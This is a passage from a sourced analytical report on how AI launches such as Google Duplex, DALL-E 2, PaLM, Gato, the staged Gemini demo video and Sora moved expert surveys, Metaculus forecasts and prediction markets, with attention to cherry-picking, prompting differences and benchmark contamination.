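No known Metaculus question from 2018 covered Duplex or automated phone calls, and Manifold and Polymarket did not yet exist. Without a forecast history, we can't tell whether a crowd overreacted. The nearest Metaculus question on language was Anthony's *2018 Winograd Schema AI challenge*, which was about significant progress on a test of ambiguous pronouns. Its 72 forecasters gave a 33% chance, but their forecast can't be scored because the question resolved as ambiguous.

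*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers in May and June 2016. It asked 31 of them when AI could provide phone banking services as well as human operators, without annoying customers more than humans do. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 8.2 years, or by about 2024. Phone banking is much harder than Duplex's job because the operator has to deal with whatever problem the customer brings, such as a lost card or a confusing website, whereas Duplex makes the call and sets the subject.

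Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked about the same milestone in a survey that ran mostly in autumn 2019. They also recalculated the 2016 result with a different method of combining the answers, which gave a 50% date of 2022.4 for the 2016 survey and 2025.9 for the 2019 survey. Another method gives 2024.7 for 2016 and 2026.2 for 2019. By both methods, researchers expected the milestone later after the Duplex launch than before it.

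The later dates in the 2019 survey do not mean that the researchers were unimpressed. The 2016 survey asked when the milestone would be feasible for a leading laboratory, while the 2019 survey asked when somebody would achieve it and make it public. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this change could have moved the dates later even if nobody had changed their mind. The 2019 survey also came after the New York Times report, so any excitement about the launch could have faded. Only two people gave dates for this milestone in both surveys, which is far too few to represent the field. On average, they gave it a 50% chance within 20 years in 2016 and within 30 years in 2019.

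The wording of a question can change forecasts as much as three years of news. In 2016, researchers who were asked how long it would take for the event to have a 50% chance of happening gave a median of six years. Those who were asked for the probability that it would happen within ten years gave a median of only 40%.

*Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander's essay on these surveys, compares the 2016 answers with those from a 2022 survey that used the same wording. The median date for phone banking had moved from 2022 to 2027, which was about six years away in the first survey and five in the second. Alexander suggests that experts may give whatever number of years sounds reasonable for a fairly hard problem, regardless of when they are asked. If so, a launch like Duplex, or the later reports of its limits, would barely change their answers.

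### How long the success rate took to appear

The Duplex case does show how slowly a success rate can become public, even when the developer discloses some limits at once:

| Date | Days after launch | Share of calls or tasks completed without a human | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May 2018 | 0 | "The majority" | Leviathan and Matias |
| 27 June 2018 | 50 | About 80% | Nakashima |
| 22 May 2019 | 379 | About 64% of all calls, or 85% of those that began automatically | The New York Times |

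All three figures came from Google. The last one appeared eleven weeks after Newcomb reported that Duplex was available in 43 states, so the public could use the system well before they could learn how much of its work humans were doing.

A forecasting question about Duplex would have needed careful wording. If someone had asked on launch day whether the system would be available in most US states within a year, the answer would have been yes. A question on whether it would handle 75% of all calls without a human would have been harder to settle. If that question had closed on the first anniversary of the launch, the latest public figure would have been Huffman's four out of five, which supported a yes. Two weeks later, the New York Times figures would have supported a no.

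## DALL-E 2, PaLM and Gato, spring 2022

In April 2022, forecasters on Metaculus's weakly general AI question brought their median date forward by about ten years in roughly two weeks. No staged product launch preceded the change, and that month's AI news consisted of research papers, benchmark scores and selected sample images. The episode is therefore a useful comparison for later launches that relied on videos. It shows that forecasters can change their estimates substantially without a polished demonstration, whether or not the change was justified.

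### Three systems and three kinds of evidence

OpenAI's DALL-E 2 draws a picture from a written caption. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works. One model turns the caption into a list of numbers summarising what a suitable image would contain. A second draws a small image from those numbers, and two more enlarge it to 1,024 pixels on each side. The paper opens with nine striking images labelled "selected", including a teddy bear on a skateboard in Times Square.

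Ramesh and colleagues also published random samples and a test in which people compared DALL-E 2 with GLIDE, an OpenAI model from the previous December. People chose DALL-E 2's image as the more realistic 48.9% of the time and as the better match for the caption 45.3% of the time. They clearly preferred DALL-E 2 only for variety, choosing it 70.5% of the time. DALL-E 2 also beat GLIDE on an automatic measure of how closely images resemble real photographs. But a forecaster who saw only the nine selected pictures could easily have credited DALL-E 2 with progress that GLIDE had already made.

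Google published benchmark tables with PaLM, its language model with 540 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tables were systematic evidence, but the developer had produced them. According to *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024), the evaluation included about 150 tasks from BIG-bench, a large collection of language tests, and PaLM compared well with the earlier model GPT-3. PaLM could attempt a new task after seeing a few worked examples.

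DeepMind, Google's sister company, followed with Gato in May. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained one network on 604 tasks, including Atari games, image captions, conversation and stacking blocks with a robot arm. They converted words, pictures, button presses and arm movements into a single stream of numbers, and Gato learned to predict the next word or action. For most of the games and other control tasks, it learned by imitating recordings of specialised agents.

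The evidence for Gato was also mostly systematic. Reed and colleagues ran it 50 times on each simulated control task and reported that it reached at least half the specialist's score on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human on 23 Atari games. They published the first three captions it produced for each of several images "without cherry-picking". They hand-picked the sample conversations, but warned that Gato's replies were often superficial or wrong.

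### Ten years in about two weeks

PaLM and DALL-E 2 both appeared in the first week of April. Soon afterwards, an anonymous user of LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI, posted *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022). (EA is effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good.) The user gave a probability above 30% that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Marginal Revolution's *When Can/Should We Pull the Plug?* (2022) reprinted the passage containing this estimate. The user based the estimate on four recent research announcements, including PaLM and DALL-E 2. On 10 April, the user retracted the call for an alarm as "rash and ill-conceived" but stood by the probability.

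Commenters disagreed about whether Metaculus forecasters had reacted. One said that the forecasts had barely changed in recent weeks. Another replied that the median had moved from 2043 to 2039 in the past week, on a question with 298 forecasters. This was almost certainly the weakly general AI question, which had between 284 and 354 forecasters that month. A commenter also noted that the forecast dates were about a decade later on a harder Metaculus question, about the first "general" AI system.

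The crowd also agreed with the alarmed author somewhat more than its median suggested. When the median was still around 2039, the crowd gave a 25% chance that a weakly general system would arrive before April 2029. That was close to the author's 30% for a similar period, although the two estimates were for different events.

Leong's *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) reported that by 12 April the median on the weakly general AI question had moved six years earlier, to 2036. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander put the median at 2033 and called the change the sharpest correction in the question's history. He added that the median had also been at 2033 in 2020, before drifting into the 2040s. New Savanna's *Is the world coming to an end in 2033?* (2022), a blog post written the next day, later had its title updated to give the year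 as 2029. The update could reflect Gato, but that can't be checked without the update's date.

### New forecasters or new opinions

A commenter on Leong's post pointed out that the number of forecasters had risen from 284 to 354 in a month, an increase of 25%. The date could therefore have moved because existing forecasters changed their minds, or because people who already expected AI soon had joined.

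The community prediction gives more weight to recent forecasts, so the newcomers could have had a very large effect. If the 70 new forecasts were the most recent, they would carry about seven-eighths of the total weight under the weighting rule that forecasters have inferred. They could then have moved the median by years even if nobody else had updated. Some existing forecasters probably did update, which would reduce the newcomers' share, but the available figures don't separate the two groups.

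The source of the change would matter less on a real-money market, where traders could profit by correcting a price they thought was wrong. The Metaculus question also drew little visible attention just before the forecast fell. One LessWrong user counted only three comments on it in the previous month and compared the forecast to a poll.

News other than the papers could also have drawn people to the question. Early in April, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, announced on LessWrong that he expected AI to kill nearly everyone relatively soon. Scott Alexander observed on Astral Codex Ten that the post said little new about dates but had a strong emotional effect on LessWrong readers, many of whom also forecast on Metaculus. He worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt a view because others hold it and each new believer then looks like further evidence. An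 earlier debate on LessWrong had moved the forecast on a related Metaculus question by a few percentage points.

### The turn before the papers

The dates may also have begun to fall before any of these systems appeared. In the comments on *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023), one reader posted a graph of the crowd's forecasts. The pseudonymous writer Gwern noticed that the dates had drifted later throughout 2021 and then turned sharply around December. He thought PaLM, Gato and DALL-E 2 could have explained a turn after February 2022, but he could not recall any event in December that would explain this one.

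The graph showed the harder question, so it doesn't directly show when the turn came in the weakly general AI question. It was also noisy. Another commenter replied that some forecasts made in early 2022 predicted later dates than those made in late 2021, which made it impossible to identify a particular month. He suggested that the crowd had made one steep change in early 2022 and moved little afterwards. He also mentioned a possible cause of an earlier turn, growing interest in *chain-of-thought* prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering.

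The median forecast on the weakly general AI question also began to fall before the April papers appeared. It was as late as 2047 in October 2021, about 2043 when the papers appeared, and 2033 in mid-April. About four years of the fourteen-year drop therefore came before the papers, and about ten came in the fortnight after them. The early decline weakens the case that the papers started the trend, but it doesn't explain why the median fell so much faster in April.

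### The tests on the list and the general mood

PaLM's results were somewhat relevant to the language tests in the weakly general AI question, such as the one on ambiguous pronouns, but DALL-E 2's were barely relevant because none of the question's four tests involves drawing. Astral Codex Ten also named Chinchilla, a model whose results suggested that developers could get more from the same computing power by training differently. That could bring many AI milestones forward, so it was a reasonable cause for forecasts to shift somewhat, though it wasn't specific to the four tests.

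The crowd had roughly halved the expected wait, from 20 years to 10, and Alexander doubted that these advances justified such a large change. They didn't seem more important to him than GPT-3 or the original DALL-E, and he could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. If results of this size arrive every two or three years, forecasters should have expected more of them and already allowed for them in their predicted dates.

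Gato was more closely related to the question. Several people already thought that the four tests were nearly within reach separately, so the requirement for a single system was a major source of doubt. One forecaster had wondered whether anyone would combine language tasks and game playing, since no laboratory seemed to have much reason to. Gato did both. This forecaster had predicted 2034 when the crowd predicted 2042, before most of the April fall, and moved to 2026 after Gato. The forecaster's explanation refers to a specific condition in the Metaculus text, which makes this the clearest known example of someone updating on the resolution criteria.

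Gato still fell well short of the criteria. *Montezuma's Revenge*, the game named in the question, isn't among the 23 on which Gato reached human level. Gato had also learned games from experts' recordings, so it was uncertain whether it could learn a difficult new one from less than 100 hours of play. Reed and colleagues withheld the game *Boxing* from a smaller version's training, then taught that version the game from demonstrations. A network with no earlier training learned the game better. An eight-year change in the forecast was therefore a strong response to an attempt to build a combined system.

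The forecaster also admitted to deferring somewhat to the community, so even a careful reader of the criteria can pass on other people's excitement. The crowd's date had already fallen by about ten years when Gato provided the evidence that best matched the question. This timing suggests that general excitement, or a belief that AI was speeding up, caused much of the April move.

### Where the dates went next

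If the April crowd over-updated, the date should have tended to move back towards the 2040s. It moved further away:

| Date of reading | Median for weakly general AI | Recorded by |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 | Leong |
| October 2021 | 2047 | Leong |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 | Leong |
| 18 April 2022 | 2033 | Astral Codex Ten |
| 24 March 2023 | 2025 | Leong |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | Anthony |

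The shift in the forecast for the harder question also lasted. According to a Manifold copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio and try hard to expose it. The forecast moved from the early 2050s in April 2022 to about 2033 by March 2023, then changed little through March 2026. It was June 2033 in Anthony's October 2025 copy and September 2032 in a copy that Longterm Wiki, a reference website, stored in March 2026.

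Extrapolating such a fall can mislead. The reader who posted the graph in March 2023 fitted a straight line to the forecasts and found that the predicted date would match the current date on 9 October 2025. A line fitted only to the forecasts made since the start of 2022 reached that point on 31 October 2023. Both days passed with the question still open, and by late October 2025 the forecast date was more than seven years away.

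The lack of a reversal on either question is evidence against a large overreaction in April 2022, but it is weaker than it looks because ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within a year and gave forecasters new reasons to bring their dates forward. Those releases could have hidden an overreaction to the earlier papers. Neither question had resolved by the time of these readings, so the forecasts can be compared only with each other, not with actual outcomes.

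The earlier swing looks more suspicious. Between August 2020 and April 2022, the median forecast for weakly general AI moved about 15 years later and then about 14 years earlier, ending almost where it began. Some of the move to later dates may have been a reasonable response to the lack of a successor to GPT-3, as one commenter suggested. But if the April papers corrected excessive pessimism from 2021, the crowd made its main mistake during the quiet period, not when the papers appeared.

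Another critic of the April fall wrote that the same papers hadn't moved him at all, and asked what Metaculus would predict three years later, hinting that the forecast would have to move again. He was right about the direction, since the date for weakly general AI stood at 2027 in both February and July 2025. Someone objected that most forecasters would have expected a further five-year drop at some point in those three years anyway. Even a forecast with no predictable direction will often fall temporarily, so a critic deserves little credit for predicting only that it will fall at some point.

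### Scott Alexander's image bet

DALL-E 2 also led to a much narrower forecast that did get resolved. The model often failed at composition, drawing the right objects but mixing up their properties and positions. Ramesh and colleagues had reported the problem themselves, using the caption "a red cube on top of a blue cube". In June 2022, Alexander wrote that he expected such failures to disappear within months. Vitor, a commenter, thought the failures showed that the model didn't really understand the world, and that truly fixing them might require solving AI as a whole.

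The paper included some evidence in Alexander's favour. GLIDE was better than DALL-E 2 at putting colours on the right cubes, and Ramesh and colleagues suspected that the numerical summary in DALL-E 2 didn't record which property belonged to which object. If so, one design choice caused at least part of the failure.

The two men bet $100, on terms given in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. On 1 June 2025, they would have the best available image model draw ten images for each of five captions. One caption asked for an oil painting set in a factory, with a man looking at a cat in a top hat. Alexander would win if at least three captions each had at least one image that was correct in every detail. Gwern would judge any dispute. The best models of June 2022 got none of the five captions right.

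This rule allows cherry-picking, because a caption counts as a success even if only one of its ten images is right. If a model has an independent 10% chance of getting each image right, whatever the caption, it has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts at a caption and a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more captions. Alexander could therefore probably have won the bet with such a model.

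Alexander claimed victory after only three months. In September 2022, he obtained images from Google's Imagen model and judged that it had correctly drawn the cat, a llama with a bell on its tail and a farmer with a red basketball. His readers objected that the details were wrong. Edwin Chen, who ran the data-labelling company Surge, then asked his professional staff to judge the images. They accepted only the cat, because they thought the bell looked more like a globe, the farmer barely looked like one and the basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait.

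The mistake happened because someone with a stake in the result looked at nearly correct pictures and counted them as correct. The images were real and the rules were public, so neither fakery nor hidden attempts caused it. The same problem affected forecasts of the outcome. Users of a prediction market gave a 62% chance that Chen would declare the bet won by the end of 2023, but when his team checked in January 2024, they credited the newer DALL-E 3 with only two of the five captions. One miss at 62% doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, particularly as traders had to predict how strict Chen would be. Some of them reacted angrily to the verdict.

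Disagreements about how to mark the images continued as the models improved. In late 2024, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* claimed four successes for Google's latest model from only four images per caption. Alexander later counted three successes in a set of Imagen 3 images from about the same time, because the fox that one caption called for still lacked lipstick.

On 1 June 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o satisfied all five captions, each on the first attempt. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won the three-year bet, and Alexander reported the result in July. This was much stronger evidence than the terms required, because a model with a 10% success rate would get all five right on the first attempt only once in 100,000 trials. Alexander's prediction of "a few months" was still far too optimistic.

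In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that Alexander had won but disputed his claim that AI had mastered composition. The five captions had been public for three years, so they or similar examples could have entered the training data. Marcus gave GPT-4o a new caption asking for five characters, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed all four times. Because he chose a hard case, this doesn't establish a general failure rate, but it does show that success on five familiar captions could not establish general mastery. Marcus offered Alexander another bet and predicted that such failures would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

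## The Gemini launch video, December 2023

Google announced Gemini, its rival to OpenAI's GPT-4, on 6 December 2023. The same day, it published a video of the model at work and a table of benchmark scores, so forecasters received a staged demonstration and systematic evidence together. Gemini came in three sizes. Google put the middle one, Pro, into its chatbot Bard at once. The largest, Ultra, had the best scores, but Google did not release it until the following year, so outsiders could not yet check those scores.

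### The video and the prompts behind it

The video, "Hands-on with Gemini", shows a person drawing and handling objects on one side of the screen and Gemini's replies on the other. A synthetic voice comments as the person turns a squiggle into a duck. When a blue toy duck comes out, the voice says "What the quack!" Gemini then seems to follow a ball under shuffled cups, recognise shadow puppets and put sketches of planets in order. According to TechCrunch, a technology news site, the video had a million views within about a day. The site's reporter admitted that the video had weakened their earlier doubts about whether Google could compete.

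Google attached two notices to the video. Pixel Envy's *Google's Tricky Gemini Demo* quotes the opening text, which describes "showing it a series of images" and asking Gemini to reason about them. The description under the video added that "latency has been reduced and Gemini outputs have been shortened for brevity", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google admits the Gemini AI demo hands-on video was staged* (2023). Pixel Envy's writer had taken these notices to mean that the video showed a real conversation, sped up.

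Parmy Olson, a columnist at Bloomberg, asked Google how it had made the video. A spokesperson said the company had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". Gemini had not processed moving video or speech, and Google added the spoken conversation later. In *Google's Gemini Is Impressive But OpenAI Still Leads This Race*, Olson (2023) called the video "a feat in spin". Her finding was public by 7 December, the day after the launch.

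Google had explained the method on launch day in *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on its developer blog that included many of the stills and typed prompts. The video's description linked to the post, but viewers had to expand the text to see the link. Google had disclosed Duplex's human operators in a similar way, in a technical post that accompanied the demonstration.

In the video, a hand silently makes a series of gestures, and Gemini says the person is playing rock, paper, scissors. Chen shows in the post that Gemini named the game only when it received pictures of all three gestures at once, along with the typed line "What do you think I'm doing? Hint: it's a game." When it received the pictures one at a time, it described the open hand as an open hand, took the fist for someone knocking on a wooden door, and read the two fingers as the number two.

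The typed prompt for the planets also included a hint, telling Gemini to consider the distance from the sun, while the voice in the video asks only whether the order is correct. For the cup game, the prompt numbered the three positions and gave two worked examples of a swap, each with the ball's new place. Gemini then saw a third swap and placed the ball correctly. A model guessing which two of the three cups had moved would be right one time in three, so this one success is at most three times as likely if the model understands the game as it is if the model guesses. Chen also wrote that Gemini sometimes failed, especially when the swap involved two empty cups, but gave no failure rate.

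A reader of Tom's Hardware argued that Google had skipped only the routine steps of turning speech into text and video into stills, and that Gemini had still done the reasoning. This is reasonable for the speech but less so for the stills, because a person who picks out the three frames that matter, puts them side by side and mentions a game has already done much of the work of recognizing what is happening.

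Google defended the video for several days. A spokesperson asked TechCrunch to remove the word "faked" from its headline. On 11 December, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Bard, told a conference that the video was "completely real" and that all the prompts and responses were real, according to *Google VP Sissie Hsiao* (Robison, 2023). TechCrunch had already accepted that Gemini seemed to have generated the responses. Her claim about the prompts is harder to reconcile with Chen's post.

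Oriol Vinyals, a research vice president at Google DeepMind, had partly answered this by posting a version in which Gemini solved the planets question without the hint about the sun. However, an earlier instruction in that version told Gemini that it was an expert on planets and should consider the sequence of objects. Vinyals also wrote that the video showed what products built with Gemini "could look like", which is a much weaker claim than saying Gemini already worked that way.

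### The benchmark table

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, quoted the main claim of Google's technical report, that Ultra had achieved the best results yet on 30 of 32 benchmarks. The 30 were 10 of the 12 tests of text and reasoning and all 20 tests of images, video and speech. Robison, citing another news site, wrote that Ultra had beaten GPT-4 on 30 of 32. That is a different claim, because on many of the video tests the previous record was Google's own. For a market on whether Gemini would write and reason better than GPT-4, the relevant result was the 10 of 12 on text and reasoning.

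The margins on those tests were mostly small. Dataku's *Google Gemini benchmarks vs GPT-4* (2023), an anonymous blog post, copied out these scores among others:

| Test | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics problems) | 94.4% | 92.0% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 67.0% |
| Natural2Code (short programs) | 74.9% | 73.9% |
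| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks) | 83.6% | 83.1% |
| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.4 | 80.9 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 87.8% | 95.3% |

Mowshowitz averaged the results on every test for which the older GPT-3.5 also had a score. The averages were 61 for GPT-3.5, 79.05 for GPT-4 and 80.1 for Ultra, so Ultra's lead over GPT-4 was about 6% of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

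The MMLU score drew the most criticism because Google had prompted the two models differently. GPT-4 received five worked examples and then answered. Gemini wrote out its reasoning 32 times for each question and gave the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Otherwise, it gave a single answer without written reasoning.

Voting of this kind can raise a score considerably, though it is not cherry-picking, because the answer is chosen without using the answer key. Suppose a model gets a question right on 60% of independent attempts and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer. The majority answer from 32 attempts will then be right about 87% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties, compared with 60% for someone who asks a chatbot once.

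GPT-4 scored higher than Gemini when each model saw five examples and answered once, but Gemini scored higher when each had 32 attempts. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge wondered why Google had not led with the second comparison, which was fair and favored Gemini. According to Coagulopath's *(…using dumbassed prompts?)*, Microsoft and OpenAI soon raised GPT-4's score to 90.10% with their own elaborate prompting method, compared with Gemini's 90.04%. Prompting alone could therefore account for a gap of a few points on this test.

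Google, in turn, strongly implied in its report that OpenAI's training data had contained material related to HellaSwag, a test on which GPT-4 easily beat Gemini. Google noted that adding certain website extracts to Gemini's training raised its score to 96%. Mowshowitz found that disappointing even if true.

Like the video, the table could excite people. Liv Boeree, a science communicator, concluded from it that Google had passed GPT-4 on almost every benchmark and might have the world's most powerful model. Gary Marcus thought Gemini had matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4, which fits the averages better.

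Within a month, outside researchers had found that Pro, the version the public could use, did worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo on most tasks, as AIPressRoom's *Google Gemini is not even as good as GPT-3.5 Turbo* reported. This was weak evidence about Ultra, which became available in February 2024. Coagulopath, a blogger, then asked Ultra for historical events involving Italians in years divisible by five. Without web access, Ultra got 3 of 12 right, while GPT-4's lists were usually about 75% right. The blogger judged Ultra worse than GPT-4 overall but better at creative writing.

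Willison (2024) shared a more favorable review by Ethan Mollick, who studies the use of AI, which described Gemini Ultra as the first real competitor to GPT-4. A reader of Understanding AI's *Why is Google still lagging behind OpenAI?* posted answers from both models side by side, and visitors' votes were mixed. None of these trials was large, but together their results are about what one would expect from two models of similar strength.

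### What the markets recorded

Traders were confident in Gemini well before Google showed it. *AI #27*, an issue of Mowshowitz's newsletter from a few months earlier, reported that Manifold traders gave an 82% chance of a release in 2023 and a similar chance that Gemini would be superior to GPT-4. Coagulopath recalled that a Manifold market on whether people would widely consider Gemini better than GPT-4 peaked at about 80% in November, and admitted having "voted with the herd".

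Traders based these prices on Google's resources and its executives' promises. They had not yet seen a demonstration, so if they were overconfident, a demonstration was not the cause. In June, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had told Wired that his company's next system would eclipse ChatGPT. On Manifold's *Will Google Gemini do as well as GPT-4 on Sparks of AGI*, a small market about a set of tasks from a Microsoft paper, one trader called the bet easy because Hassabis had belittled ChatGPT so early in Gemini's training.

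The figure of about 60% comes from a comment that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum early on 10 December. By then both the benchmark table and the truth about the video had been public for more than two days, so it is impossible to tell from the comment which of them moved the price. Some of the fall may have come before the launch, since the 80% was a November peak. A complete trading history would only partly separate these causes. Bloomberg questioned the benchmarks as well as the video and, according to a summary by Mezha.Media, considered Ultra's lead over GPT-4 mostly minimal. Traders who read both criticisms would have reacted to them at the same time.

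The size of the fall was reasonable, whatever caused it. A move from 80% to 60% takes the odds from 4:1 to 3:2, which means traders were treating the news as about 2.7 times as likely if Gemini was not going to earn the better reputation as if it was. A narrow lead that depended on the prompting could justify that by itself, because a much stronger model would have given Google wider margins to report. The exposure of the video gave traders a reason to trust Google's other claims less, but almost no evidence about how well Gemini handled text.

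Forecasters could also have overreacted briefly even if the price fell overall. The price could have jumped for some hours on 6 December, while people were sharing the video, then dropped below its starting point.

The markets' resolutions don't help much in judging the December prices. Manifold's *Will Google Gemini perform better (text) than GPT-4?* was to resolve as soon as accurate evaluations existed. One trader immediately asked how to treat Ultra, which Google said beat GPT-4 but which nobody could use, and another suggested waiting for it. Manifold didn't resolve the market until February 2025, when it recorded a YES based on a comparison between Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 and GPT-4o, neither of which existed at the launch. A trader objected that the original announcement was closer to the intent of the rules, then recalled the dispute over 32 attempts and dropped the objection.

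Two other Manifold markets relied on Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote between unnamed models. According to Accrue's *VictorsOtherVector*, a list of one user's markets, 48 traders put the chance that Ultra would outrank a GPT-4 model there before May 2024 at 90%, and 11 traders put the chance that some version of Gemini would do so by the end of that year at 85%. Both markets have resolved, but the list shows only their prices, not their outcomes. A high price near the end of a market suggests that it resolved YES but doesn't prove it.

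The Manifold market *Will Google mostly catch up to OpenAI in LLM quality* had about 800 bettors. During 2024, one of them calculated from the Arena ratings that OpenAI's best model would beat Google's best 50.66% of the time, a lead of less than five rating points. Another later reported that a Gemini model ranked first. The market still apparently resolved NO, judging by comments posted after it closed. Its terms also required Google to have reduced ChatGPT's share of consumers, and OpenAI had meanwhile released a stronger model, o1.

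Metaculus' *What MMLU benchmark score will Google DeepMind's Gemini model have on release?* (2023) opened on 27 October and resolved on launch day. The table could settle this question directly, and the video had no bearing on it. Only nine people had made forecasts, and the scores they predicted are unknown.

### Should the launch have changed anyone's timelines?

Greenblatt's comment was part of an argument beneath *Google DeepMind releases Gemini* (Bouchard, 2023), a short post that recommended the video as "fun and impressive" and later gained a warning that it was potentially misleading. A user called JWS started the argument on 8 December, perplexed that so many people in technology circles on Twitter had hailed a major advance. JWS wrote that Google had released a model weaker than GPT-4 and promised a better one. In JWS's view, some people worried about AI risk had expected Gemini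 to be far superior and had not been sceptical enough of a product announcement dressed up as a technical report.

JWS argued that a disappointment from Google should push back people's *timelines*, their estimates of when very capable AI will arrive, because they would have brought those dates closer if Google had proved a great leap forward. JWS didn't think the benchmark table weakened this argument, because test questions often leak into training data.

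Greenblatt agreed about the direction but thought the change should be small. He found it plausible that people would have overreacted if Gemini had been somewhat better than GPT-4, and saw no reason to overreact in the other direction. He also pointed out that a mild disappointment should move a forecast much less than a huge leap would, because a mild disappointment was always likely and a huge leap was not.

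As in Carlsmith's example of GPT-6, the possible changes to a forecast, weighted by their probabilities, must cancel out. If a forecaster at 20% sees a 5% chance of a leap that would raise the forecast to 39%, an ordinary launch should lower it by only one point. JWS was right that disappointing news must change the forecast if exciting news would have, but the two changes need not be the same size.

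JWS accepted the asymmetry but replied that it protects only people who had expected little. Someone who has put much of their probability on the next year or so has more to revise and must decide which later dates to move that probability to. Many forecasters on the weakly general AI question, which requires one system to pass four fixed tests, were in this position. On 8 December the question's median was March 2026, with about 20% of the probability on 2024, about 16% on 2025, and 13% on dates that had already passed.

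The 13% is plainly an error in the aggregate, and old forecasts that nobody had revised probably account for much of it. Removing it and scaling up the rest raises the share for 2024 to 23%, but moves the median clearly later than March 2026, because 2024 and 2025 together then hold only about 41%. JWS joked that 20% on 2024 would be free money for sceptics if the money were real. Metaculus users could not profit from correcting the forecast, which may be one reason it stayed there. No forecast from just before the launch is known, so it is unclear from these figures whether Gemini moved the date.

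JWS thought the chance of success in those years was close to zero, mainly because of two conditions. One was the Turing test, because in one published experiment language models had sometimes done worse than ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. The other was the limit on SAT exams in the training data, because developers were training on nearly everything they could collect. JWS suspected that many forecasters had relied on general impressions without reading the conditions. JWS added that forecasters who expected some other kind of AI to pass the tests should react less to each new language model.

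Greenblatt said the forecast was broadly reasonable but the question was poor. He thought that a version of GPT-4 able to read images probably already met the conditions on ambiguous pronouns and the SAT, and might manage *Montezuma's Revenge*. Passing the Turing test would, in his view, depend on how hard the judges tried and whether anyone bothered to run it. He suggested using an SAT exam written after the model's training, and JWS responded by quoting the question's limit of ten exams. Greenblatt replied that this "certainly changes my view" of whether the question would resolve soon. He had defended the forecast without taking account of one of the question's written conditions, which gave some support to JWS's suspicion.

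JWS conceded more on the Gemini markets. Greenblatt had first objected that *AI #27* was not so confident, but he withdrew this and granted that Mowshowitz had been "pretty wrong", though he thought Manifold had not done badly. JWS called the fall from 80% to 60% a decent update and admitted judging the response mainly from Twitter, which is unrepresentative and prone to hype. JWS still complained that the market's rules seemed to depend on a mathematics benchmark that had little to do with being better. Greenblatt said that the people around him had a measured reaction, and that he expected to learn much more from GPT-5 within a year or two.

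Both also thought that Google had lost some credibility as a competitor. TechCrunch went further and wrote that the company, already behind its rivals, might have done itself further damage. That view later became badly outdated. The Deep View's *Prediction markets* reported that by December 2025 Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026. In May 2026 The Philadelphia Inquirer described a growing consensus in Silicon Valley that Google had caught up and could win the race, with 900 million people regularly using Gemini.

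## Sora, February 2024

Sora was OpenAI's system for generating video from a written description. OpenAI announced it on 15 February 2024 with a page of clips and a technical report, but did not release it to the public. Within four days, the price of a Manifold market on AI-made feature films rose from about 30% to about 40%. This rise is unusually easy to connect to a demonstration, because a blogger reported the prices from before and after the launch, and OpenAI published no test scores that could have caused it.

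### The clips and the disclosed failures

The clips ran for up to a minute and included a Californian gold-rush town and golden retriever puppies playing in snow. Fortune (2024) judged them more lifelike than anything from rival systems. It quoted the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, who said the launch felt like "another ChatGPT/DALL-E moment for AI".

OpenAI's technical report, *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024), outlines the method. Sora compresses video into a smaller numerical form and divides it into patches, each covering a small area of the picture for a short time. To make a video, it starts with patches of random noise and removes the noise over many steps, guided by the description. It works on many frames at once, which helps it keep a person's appearance the same when they leave the picture and return.

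OpenAI stated on its launch page, *Sora*, that the model had generated every video there "without modification". If so, each clip was a complete output, unlike the edited Gemini video, and the main unknown for viewers was how many other clips OpenAI had discarded. OpenAI gave no success rate, and its technical report described Sora's abilities and limits only in words and examples.

OpenAI disclosed the kinds of mistakes Sora made. It warned that a person in a video might bite a cookie without leaving a mark, and that Sora could confuse left and right or fail to follow a camera path. In the technical report, it added that glass did not shatter realistically and that objects could appear from nowhere. It also published clips of failures. CSS Magic, in *OpenAI's Sora Video Model Is Hyped*, described one of a runner moving in the wrong direction and another of five wolf pups at play.

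Viewers found further mistakes in the clips that OpenAI had presented as successes. Scientific American's *Everything to Know About OpenAI's New Text-to-Video Generator, Sora* describes one in which a necklace disappears in some shots and a leather jacket grows longer. *Generated Video Gets Real(er)* describes another in which two pirate ships fight in a cup, and the rim of the cup later rises out of the waves. According to the Scientific American article, OpenAI had probably cherry-picked many of the clips. The article also quotes Hany Farid, a computer scientist at Berkeley, who expected such flaws to become much rarer if video generation progressed as image generation had.

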